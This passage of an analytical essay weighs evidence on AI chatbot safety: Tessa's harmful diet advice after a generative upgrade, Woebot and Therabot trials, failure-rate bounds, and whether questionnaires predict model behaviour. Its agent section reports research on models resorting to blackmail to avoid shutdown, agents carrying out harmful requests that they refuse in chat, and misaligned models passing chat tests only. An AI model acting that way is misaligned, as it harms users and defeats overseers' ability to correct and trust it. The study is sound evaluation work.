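| | Women who passed the trial's screening | Visitors to NEDA's website |
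|---|---|---|
| **Scripted answers** | The trial of 700 women | Several months in 2022, with user counts and perhaps one complaint |
| **Generated answers** | Nobody in the trial | Until May 2023, with complaints, screenshots and Cass's own count of bad messages |

It isn't clear whom NEDA meant Tessa to serve. The Wall Street Journal reported that the charity offered Tessa to visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to those it judged to have one already. The Hospitalist, citing Fitzsimmons-Craft, had earlier reported that NEDA would offer it to people who screened positive for a disorder as well as to those at high risk. According to WYSU, NEDA also promoted Tessa as a resource for people "struggling with eating disorders". Whatever the rule was, it did not stop someone with Maxwell's history from using the bot.

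During development, too, some of the chatbot's users probably had eating disorders. Chan and colleagues describe a screening survey that excluded anyone with a clinical or subclinical eating disorder, but the test behind it correctly identified only 55% of people with purging disorder, compared with 90% of people with anorexia. And only 210 of the 2,409 users in the transcript review had completed the survey. The other 2,199 arrived through social media. The transcripts are therefore better evidence than the trial of how the script would treat NEDA's visitors, and those from before the repairs contained serious mistakes.

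The trial's results can't be reweighted to represent people with a current eating disorder. The trial deliberately excluded them, and any whom the screening test missed could not be identified as a group, so there is no known group of participants to give more weight to.

Maxwell's opening question was an ordinary one that a woman at high risk could just as easily have asked. If the developers are right that no stored message contained a calorie target, the old Tessa could not have given either of them one. It would probably have replied that it had no answer yet, as it did to other unexpected questions. The new system therefore accounts for the advice, but the danger depended on who read it, and was far greater for a visitor with anorexia than for one without.

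When two changes reinforce each other like this, there is no single correct way to divide the added harm between them. Suppose the script harms 1 in 1,000 screened users and 3 in 1,000 users with a current disorder, and the generative version harms 2 and 12 in 1,000 respectively. Moving from the script with screened users to the generative version with users who have a current disorder adds 11 cases per 1,000. The change of system accounts for 1 of those cases if we make it first and 9 if we make it second, and the change of users accounts for the rest. Nobody has published the rates needed to do even this calculation for Tessa.

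### One bad message in a thousand

The closest thing to a failure rate comes from Thompson, who told the Wall Street Journal that Cass had judged about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over the holiday weekend, or 0.1%, to be unhealthy. At that rate, a sample the size of the developers' last 26,305 lines would contain about 26 unhealthy messages on average. The developers found only minor errors in those lines.

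The comparison suggests that the upgrade made Tessa worse, but it can't show by how much, because users' messages had changed too. Thompson described the weekend's traffic as a 600% increase, so about six in every seven messages were beyond the usual volume. According to Cass, many visitors were testing the bot with questions about weight loss. The judges also differed. The developers had looked for anything that harmed a user's experience, whereas Cass was assessing its own product during a scandal.

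The figure also understates the risk to people who asked about weight. Maxwell received several pieces of harmful advice in one conversation, so the 25 messages may have gone to only a handful of people. If users had asked 500 questions about weight that weekend, 25 bad answers would have been a 5% failure rate on the subject where mistakes mattered most.

Thompson also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaining to NEDA. The Washington Times (2023) quotes a statement in which she put the figure at "more than 2,500". The claim that nobody complained is hard to reconcile with the complaint NEDA had passed on in October 2022. Someone with an eating disorder may also welcome advice on cutting calories, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety.

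### Which conclusions failed

The claim that Tessa couldn't go off the rails was the clearest failure. Like the alcohol helpline's guarantee, it was true only while every reply was stored, yet people kept repeating it for months after Cass switched on the generative feature. Somebody needed to find out which system was running, because neither better statistics nor a larger trial would have prevented this mistake.

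The trial provided no evidence that even the original, scripted Tessa was safe for people with a current eating disorder. It also couldn't show that Tessa could adequately replace a human helpline, because it compared the bot with a waiting list. Callers to the helpline had included suicidal people and girls as young as 11, whereas the developers had written the programme for women aged 18 to 30. NEDA says it never intended Tessa to replace the helpline, but its leaders had told some staff and volunteers otherwise.

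Nobody has refuted the trial's finding that the script modestly reduced concern about weight and shape. Women who completed the eight conversations after the upgrade may have benefited as much as those in the trial, if the conversations stayed the same, but nobody has published measurements showing whether these women benefited. It is also unknown how many visitors received generated answers, how many of them were ill, and whether any were harmed. The people known to have received the diet advice were mostly testing the bot.

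The developers had expected a changing system to make mistakes and recommended reading transcripts regularly, but by 2023 Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development. In the incidents that became public, users found the bad replies. Rauws said that Cass could fix a flaw within an hour once a user pointed it out, but someone first had to receive the harmful answer and recognise it as harmful.

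Researchers have since begun to study some of the people the original trial left out. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, tested a different rule-based chatbot in people aged 16 and over who were waiting for eating disorder treatment. Veeva lists a planned trial of a prevention chatbot for 400 people aged 13 to 17. Like the original trial, it excludes anyone with a clinical or subclinical disorder. Fitzsimmons-Craft is also working on a new chatbot for eating disorder counselling. According to WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* (2025), it is rule-based and "not generative AI at this stage".

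## What do trials comparing scripted and generative chatbots show?

Nobody compared the scripted and generative versions of Tessa on the same kind of users, but Woebot Health did so for its own mental health chatbot, Woebot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 160 American adults were randomly assigned to use a generative version (81 people) or a rules-based one (79 people) for two weeks.

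Both versions of Woebot had the same few features. They asked users how they felt, then either helped them question a negative thought, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), or asked them to name three things they were grateful for. In the generative version, OpenAI models, mainly text-davinci-003 from 2022, wrote some of the replies.

Woebot Health added guardrails to the models, which are rules and classifiers that check a generative model's inputs and outputs. A classifier first checked each message. If it detected an intention to harm oneself or others, the message never reached the model, and the user could open a list of helplines. Another classifier steered off-topic messages back to the exercise. Each prompt included instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice. A content filter and a check for banned words then screened the model's answer before the user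 saw it.

| | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (scale of 8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the bot after three days (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Users' problems reflected accurately | 98% (286 of 292) | 69% (178 of 258) |
| Exchanges per user | 267 | 342 |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |

The two versions differed most clearly in how well they understood people. After a user described a problem, Woebot summarized it and asked whether it had understood, and the researchers counted how often the user agreed. Each person described only three or four problems on average, so the gap of 29 percentage points is too large to come from a few unusual users. It supports the earlier argument that scripts can do harm by misunderstanding people. The measure is lenient, though. In the example that Campellone and colleagues print,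 a user says that the day was stressful and that they are depressed. Woebot replies that the stress seems to have left them feeling down, which would be hard to disagree with.

The similar satisfaction scores don't establish that the two versions are equally satisfying, because Campellone and colleagues did not recruit enough people to detect differences between the groups. Given the spread of scores they report, the generative version could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 points less satisfying than the script to 1.5 points more. The larger of those differences is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than the average effect of rule-based chatbots on depression. The trial also did not compare changes in depression or anxiety, so it can't show whether the generative version kept the script's benefits.

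Users apparently could not tell which version they had. Two thirds of the generative group guessed correctly, but only one third of the scripted group did. If everyone picked one of the two, about two thirds of each group believed they had the generative version. Different beliefs about the bot are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

One reason may be that most of the generative version was still scripted. Its users had about 21,600 exchanges, but the researchers counted only 2,207 generated responses. If an exchange means one message and its reply, the model contributed to roughly a tenth of them. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding a small amount of closely supervised generation to a script.

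### No failures in 2,207 responses

After the trial, two members of the study team read every generated response. A response failed if it gave advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. None failed, and Campellone and colleagues report that the guardrails were 100% successful.

The paper also lists four responses as undesirable. Three were replies in Spanish to one user who had written in Spanish. The results count these as passes, but the discussion section calls them a "guardrail break". The fourth went to someone who had said only that they were hungover. Woebot replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". Clinicians would surely call that a failure on the charity's alcohol helpline, but it passed here because the list of failures didn't include encouragement to drink.

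Even with the list as it stands, a failure rate of zero in a sample doesn't mean a rate of zero in use. Suppose each response fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ responses in a row are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(1-p)^n &= 0.05 \\
n \ln(1-p) &= \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \\
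p &\approx \frac{3}{n}
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the resulting bound the rule of three. For 2,207 responses the bound is 0.14%, or about one failure in 740 responses.

But responses to the same person are not independent. Three of the four undesirable ones came from a single session, because the user's choice of language affected them all. In the extreme case, something about each user determines whether all of their responses fail or none do. The trial then amounts to 81 independent tests, and the bound is 3/81, or about 3.7%. The truth is probably somewhere between. With $m$ responses per user and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, a standard approximation for the effective number of independent responses is

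$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Users received an average of about 27 generated responses each. Even a correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same user would make the 2,207 responses equivalent to about 610 independent ones and raise the bound to 0.5%.

Whatever the correlation is, 3.7% is also the upper bound on the share of similar users who would receive at least one failed response in two weeks. Up to 370 of 10,000 such users could therefore receive a failed response in that time without contradicting the trial. The same calculation applies to the absence of serious adverse events, since each arm had only about 80 people.

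These bounds assume that the reviewers caught every failure. All fifteen authors gave Woebot Health as their affiliation, so the company was assessing its own product. Independent experts can also disagree about such judgements. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026), two people rated 100 invented therapy conversations for eight kinds of risk, and a third person had to settle 49 of the 800 ratings. If the Woebot reviewers had missed a fifth of all failures at random, the bound of 0.14% would rise only to 0.17%. Failures of a kind that the reviewers didn't count as failures would be a bigger problem, because no arithmetic can correct for them.

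The bounds also apply only to the people and messages in the trial. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. The risk classifier still flagged at least one message from 20 of the 81 people in the generative group, and none of the flagged messages reached the model. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the clean record comes from the less dangerous parts of the conversations and provides little evidence about what the model would write to someone in crisis if the classifier missed the signs.

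### A generative bot with staff reading every reply

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, depends much more heavily on a language model, which its developers trained further on therapy dialogues that experts had selected. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the other 104 were on a waiting list.

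National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, scores on a depression questionnaire scored out of 27 fell by 6.1 points among Therabot's users and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. The benefits for anxiety and concern about weight were about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks, which is large for a chatbot.

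Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% reduction in depression symptoms among chatbot users. That figure does not subtract the improvement among people on the waiting list, who by the eighth week had improved more than half as much as the users.

Staff read every reply after Therabot had sent it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial's good results therefore reflect both the bot and the staff's supervision. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said at the time that no generative system was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

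Woebot had no failures in 2,207 responses, but that is too few to establish that its guardrails worked better than Therabot's training. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 altogether. If each message got one reply, the 13 corrections mean that staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. If Woebot's responses failed independently at that rate, there would be a 35% chance of finding no failures in 2,207. Even at the 0.1% rate that Cass reported for Tessa, the chance would be 11%. The three teams defined a bad reply differently, so these rates can't be used to rank the bots.

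The Therabot trial also does not show that generation works better than a script, because nobody in it used a scripted chatbot. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* reports a two-week trial of the original, scripted Woebot among college students, with an information-only group for comparison. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, the benefit for depression was about 0.44 standard deviations, and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. Therabot did reduce anxiety, but the difference in results could be because its users had more serious problems, used it for twice as long or were compared with people who got nothing.

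### Averages over two kinds of bot

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds an average reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations. It finds no effect on anxiety across eight studies.

If a review mixes scripted and generative bots, its average is a weighted sum of their effects. Suppose, for illustration, that scripted bots supplied 90% of the weight behind the figure of 0.40. Scripted bots might then reduce depression by 0.45 standard deviations while generative ones increase it by 0.05:

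$$0.9 \times 0.45 + 0.1 \times (-0.05) = 0.40$$

The reductions might also be 0.30 for scripted bots and 1.30 for generative ones, which gives the same average. The pooled figure is good evidence that the chatbots tested helped on the whole, but it is almost no evidence about the kind that contributed least.

Du and colleagues, whose estimate for rule-based bots and depression appeared earlier, also calculated a separate one for bots that use language models. These bots reduced depression by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.73 to 1.55. For anxiety, the average reduction was 0.71, with an interval from −0.33 to 1.76. Both averages are higher than those for rule-based bots, but the intervals are wide enough to include both substantial harm and an implausibly large benefit. The trials were too few or too varied to show whether bots that use language models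 work better than rule-based ones.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* reaches a similar result for adolescents and young adults. The average reduction in depression was 0.43 standard deviations, but 81% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Retrieval-based bots had the strongest and most reliable effect, and rule-based bots had a smaller effect. The estimate for generative bots was again large but too uncertain to be statistically significant.

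Separating scripted from generative chatbots works only if reviewers label them correctly. *The Digital Mirror*, a 2026 review, lists Woebot, Tess and Wysa among the "first GenAI therapy systems" and credits them with reducing anxiety and depression, but the early evidence for these products came from scripted or retrieval-based versions.

Counting favourable reviews doesn't help much either. Tieu and colleagues found three reviews in which chatbots improved depression but not anxiety, and three in which they improved both. But many of the reviews they gathered drew heavily on the same trials, so when two of those reviews agree, they may be reporting the same data.

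### The missing safety record of scripted bots

All these averages concern symptoms. The older trials mostly lack a separate safety record that researchers could compare with the new one. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, note that few studies of earlier chatbots treated safety as a primary outcome. They attribute this largely to the scripts, which left little room for unpredictable output.

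That was a reasonable way to save effort while the chatbots were scripted. But when an operator adds a generative model, there is usually no measured rate of harm from the scripted system, so there would be little to transport even if the conditions for transporting a result were met.

Olisaeloka and colleagues examined 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots. Only the Woebot and Therabot trials reported formal monitoring of adverse events, and none of the 21 defined the term. Some of the other studies still found problems. HopeBot, a voice chatbot that screens for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. Another chatbot cited articles that did not exist. Where the remaining studies mention no harm, the reason may be that nobody checked for it.

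### Other head-to-head trials

Olisaeloka and colleagues list two other comparisons of generative and scripted systems, both from 2023. One randomly assigned Chinese adults with depression or anxiety to use Emohaa, use a rule-based chatbot, or join a waiting list. Emohaa combined a rule-based bot for CBT exercises with a partly generative one for open-ended emotional conversation, and human moderators watched for trouble, so this trial tested a hybrid, as the Woebot trial did. The other study compared a generative chatbot with a structured one for people in Peru who care for relatives with dementia.

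Several newer trials compare specialised generative chatbots with general ones. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy bot, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone. The therapy bot's users did somewhat better on depression and anxiety, but no differences between the groups were significant. Zhu, Gu and colleagues randomised 501 Mandarin-speaking adults to a specialised counselling model, ChatGPT, an e-book or a waiting list. Such trials can show whether specialised training is worthwhile, but because they have no scripted arm, they can't show whether the older evidence on scripted bots applies to generative ones.

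Some studies have no comparison group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), for example, followed 305 adults who used a mental health model built by Slingshot AI. A study like this can show that people will use a bot, but any improvement among them could have happened without it. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved substantially without using the bot.

### A month of open conversation

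Neither the Woebot trial nor the main outcomes of the Therabot trial covered reliance on the chatbot, which is a possible harm. People have limited reason to keep using a scripted bot that leads them through a few fixed exercises, but a generative bot that will discuss anything at any hour might become a substitute for friends.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured four outcomes that trials of therapy bots rarely include: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of them, but people who chose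 to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The researchers randomised the kind of conversation, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot. Confounding could therefore explain the link between use and loneliness, since lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more often. All participants had ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

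The earlier *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found the opposite pattern, with loneliness falling more over one week among people who sent more messages to a companion chatbot. That analysis was exploratory and only just statistically significant, and it too compared people who had chosen how much to write. Both studies could be right if a chatbot comforts people at first and displaces other company later. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot and follow them for months.

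People do not necessarily use a generative chatbot more than a scripted one. In the Woebot trial, the generative group had about a fifth fewer exchanges than the scripted group, perhaps because the generative bot needed fewer attempts to understand them. But Woebot kept returning users to a short exercise, so the result gives little reason to expect the same from a bot that lets people talk for as long as they like.

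## Do answers to fixed questions predict how a model behaves in open use?

Testers often give a generative model little more freedom than a script has. They present it with a written medical case, a multiple-choice question or a personality questionnaire, and score the answer. The model may be the same one people use at home, but the test leaves out most of what surrounds it in ordinary use.

Suppose someone with a symptom types a message $u$, reads the reply $m$ and decides what to do. For a single exchange, the chance of a right decision is

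$$P(\text{right decision}) = \sum_u P(u) \sum_m \pi(m \mid u)\, P(\text{right decision} \mid u, m)$$

where $\pi$ is again the model's probability of giving each reply. In a written case, the tester supplies one complete description, $u_0$, and treats the model's answer as the decision. The score is then just $\pi(\text{right answer} \mid u_0)$. The factors at either end of the formula, which are about people, have dropped out.

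A multiple-choice question also keeps the model from writing its own answer, so it can't hedge, refuse or ask for more details. Most tests stop after one reply, so the model can't clear up a misunderstanding later, and a user can't argue it out of a good answer. A model also needs tools to delete a file rather than just write about deleting it.

The score may still be informative if the test has construct validity, meaning it measures what its makers say it measures. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of an extraversion questionnaire. Psychologists can rely on it only if people who score high also behave in an extraverted way outside the test.

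### Medical cases with people in between

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Oxford in which 1,298 people in the UK played patients in scenarios written by doctors. One scenario involved a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother who was always out of breath. Some participants typed their own questions to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants then decided what condition might explain the symptoms and where to seek help.

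The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026) reports the results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose a correct course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. A GP who worked on the study writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that chatbot users were less likely than the control group to identify the condition.

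Even a perfect score for the models alone would not have shown that they help people, because only the control group shows how people do without a chatbot. Applying a standard reduction to the models' scores would not have predicted the results either, because the drop differed by task. When people used the models, scores were at least 60 percentage points lower than the models' own on identifying the condition, but may have been as little as 12 points lower on choosing what to do.

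Some of the loss happened before the model replied, when participants described their symptoms. Lumley (2026), in *Medical chatbots*, describes a scenario based on a bleed around the brain, with a sudden severe headache and a stiff neck. One participant stressed how suddenly the headache had started, and the chatbot correctly told them to call an ambulance. Another didn't mention this and was told to lie down in a dark room, which is advice suited to a migraine. Lumley points out that doctors learn which questions to ask.

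The GP writes in Gavi that chatbots frequently mentioned the right diagnosis, but participants didn't always notice or remember it. Bean and colleagues add that the replies often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart.

Moderate losses can combine, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 60% of users mention the decisive symptom, and the model names the condition 95% of the time when they do and 30% of the time when they don't. It then names the condition in 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69% of conversations. If half of the users in those conversations give that condition as their own answer, and nobody else gets it right, 34.5% of users answer correctly. A test with complete written cases measures only the 95%. The real size of each loss is uncertain, because the Oxford researchers inspected just 30 conversations by hand.

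The Oxford researchers concluded that simulated interactions, in which a second language model types the patient's messages, also fail to predict the problems that arise with people. One reason, according to eNCA's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*, is that real participants, unlike simulated patients, often left out relevant information.

Simulated users also behave differently from real ones in customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 airline and shopping tasks with an AI agent, and compared these people with 31 language models playing the customer. The simulated customers gave complete information early, cooperated too readily and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

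Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users overstated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the error. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

The models in the Oxford study all date from 2024, and the participants were acting out symptoms they didn't have. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, studied people with real symptoms. They randomly assigned 13,917 people, through the Fitbit app, to five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. In one version, users led the conversation, as they do with most consumer chatbots. In the other four, the assistant interviewed users before suggesting diagnoses, and its accuracy was about 28% higher on average.

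Two of the interviewing versions used the standard questions that doctors learn, and one of these asked the same questions whatever the user said. Together they listed the right diagnosis among their top five suggestions 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the versions that chose their own questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. So an interview can recover much of what users leave out, even with a fixed list of questions. But Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's suggestions, and didn't test whether users would have understood them and acted on them. With the invented figures above, a perfect interview would raise the final result only from 34.5% to 47.5%.

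Few evaluations of generative AI take account of how people interact with it. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% did.

### Forced choices and free answers

Researchers can use political questionnaires to isolate the effect of answer format by putting the same proposition to a model in several ways. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* with the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer.

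Without a prompt that forced a choice, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked an answer, and the most compliant model picked one for about three quarters of the propositions. The other responses usually stated that the model had no opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore measures which side a model takes in a situation where it would usually take none.

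Next, Röttger and colleagues asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write short opinion pieces, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

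This one-sided pattern suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also raises this possibility and therefore uses both formats to test for political bias. If the format shifted every model's answers equally, researchers could correct for it, or at least trust the ranking of models.

A newer test of small open models suggests that answers to fixed questions can't predict how a model behaves in open use. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses questions that don't give enough information to answer, so a model shows bias if it falls back on a stereotype. Mistral 7B had the highest bias score in the multiple-choice format (16.4%) but the lowest in free text (1.4%). From multiple choice to free text, accuracy rose from 50% to 81% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fell from 79% to 66% for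 a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because another language model sorted the free-text answers and sometimes counted them as "unknown" too readily.

Not every comparison turns out this way, and *GYROval* (2026) describes the direction of the format's effect as disputed. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports a test of geopolitical preferences in seven models. When the models could reason at length before answering, six kept the direction of their forced-choice preference, and the seventh was close to neutral both times. But the models still had to choose A or B at the end, so the test can't show what they would write in answer to an open question.

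*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. This is a reasonable case for using the test to compare how models answer questionnaires. It doesn't establish that the answers predict how models behave in open use, because questionnaires that all force a choice could give similar results by sharing the same error.

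### From questionnaires to agents

The gap between a model's answers and its behaviour grows when the model has tools. An AI agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information, gives it tools and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argued in March 2026 that safety questionnaires don't represent how agents built from the same models behave. They write that using a questionnaire as evidence of general safety requires assuming that the model's answers match its behaviour inside any relevant scaffold, and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. They focus on the first assumption, which they think researchers have neglected.

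In one hypothetical example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. An agent in the same position would see a stream of workplace material, including lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a product update. It would have to work out that the update meant its own replacement, and nobody would ask it about copying itself. It could also act in many small steps that each looked harmless, responding to what happened after each one. Its scaffold would also supply memory and prompts for planning, which change how the model processes the situation.

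These differences are real but may be harmless, like the hospital patients' greater enthusiasm for chatbots. The argument needs evidence that scaffolds change how safely models behave, but some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is about ability. For example, Schick and colleagues found that a model with tools scored 27.3% on questions about time, while a similar model without them scored 3.9%. Greater ability makes a bad tendency more dangerous, but it doesn't show that the tendency has changed.

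They also cite Lynch and colleagues, who found that agents resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. Showing a gap between answers and behavior would require comparing this result with the same models' answers to a questionnaire about blackmail. The most relevant evidence compares the same model in chat and as an agent. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Chat behavior was a poor guide to agentic behavior in both comparisons, so replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended chat tests would not be enough.

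Another premise is that small changes in wording often change a model's answers, which makes questionnaires unreliable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that averaging over many wordings would help much, because behaviours often differ in kind rather than by degree. Their doubt seems too strong, because the share of wordings that lead to a harmful answer is meaningful even if each answer is either harmful or harmless. However, testers choose the wordings, and their mix may be very different from the mix of situations an agent meets in use.

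Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat. They also propose a way to test construct validity. Researchers would train "model organisms", models known to have a particular dangerous tendency, and check whether the assessment detects it in various scaffolds and situations. Passing this test would not be enough to validate an assessment, since a model deliberately trained to have a fault may show it more openly than one that acquired it by accident. They therefore suggest using naturally occurring cases as well.

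### When answers matched behaviour

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested construct validity by comparing models' answers with their behaviour. He wrote 300 questions about chatbot habits, such as refusing too often or adding needless disclaimers, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. He then collected 2,500 open-ended replies from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

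The questionnaire was very consistent, but the average correlation between a model's answers and people's ratings of its behaviour was only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings can't fully explain this. If the ratings have reliability $\rho$, the highest expected correlation is about $\sqrt{\rho}$, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.78 across the five traits. People rated caution most reliably, yet the models' descriptions of their own caution correlated at −0.14 with the ratings. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

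Contreras also found that using a language model as the judge can make a questionnaire look more predictive than it is. For responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, models' answers correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people.

Earlier work, including *The Personality Illusion* (2025), had found similar gaps with human personality tests. This may be because broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, and then had them do the task in the same conversation. The correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy (going along with others' opinions) and 0.22 for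 risk-taking. Pooled over all the models and all the kinds of question asked about these three behaviours, it was 0.40, about as high as in studies of people. Answers to broad personality questions had correlations of no more than 0.07 with the same behaviours.

This is the best evidence that fixed questions can predict behaviour, but the model's answers were still in the conversation when it did the task. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, so the questionnaire may have partly caused the behaviour it seemed to predict. Ordinary users don't start by giving a chatbot a questionnaire. When the researchers moved the questions and the task into separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy but survived for honesty and implicit bias. They attribute the difference to how firmly each behaviour is fixed by something outside the current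 conversation, such as training. Implicit bias barely changed between conversations, whereas sycophancy depended on the prompt.

Even when a model's answers reliably predict its behavior, the correlation can be negative. Within a conversation, the correlation for implicit bias was −0.59, so stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. The researchers had expected this from studies of people who try to suppress their biases, but a tester who took the stated intentions at face value would have expected less stereotyping where there was more. The relationship also varied between models, with an overall correlation of 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

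Asking specific questions is not enough by itself to predict a model's behavior, either. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares 25 models' answers with their choices in scenarios derived from the same statements and finds that the answers predict the choices poorly.

The two correlations, 0.40 and 0.09, also answer different questions. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the settings and instructions of each model and checked whether its answers and behaviour changed together. Contreras checked whether the answers put different models in the right order, which is what a charity choosing between two models for its helpline would need. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model with the higher score also shows more of the behaviour is

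$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With Contreras's average correlation of 0.09, the charity would pick the right model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.40 between models would raise that to 63%.

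## Did findings from small game-playing agents hold for language models?

Much of the early evidence on how AI systems go wrong comes from small agents in video games and simple simulated worlds. Like a scripted chatbot, such an agent has a short list of possible outputs, often just four moves, but nobody writes the rules for choosing among them. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. Developers now train language models partly this way, which is one reason to expect similar failures.

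A finding about small agents may only partly hold for language models. A language model might fail in the same way but for a different reason or much less often, or the same remedy might not work. Of the five kinds of safety claim, the claim that a failure can happen carries over most easily.

### The boat that went in circles

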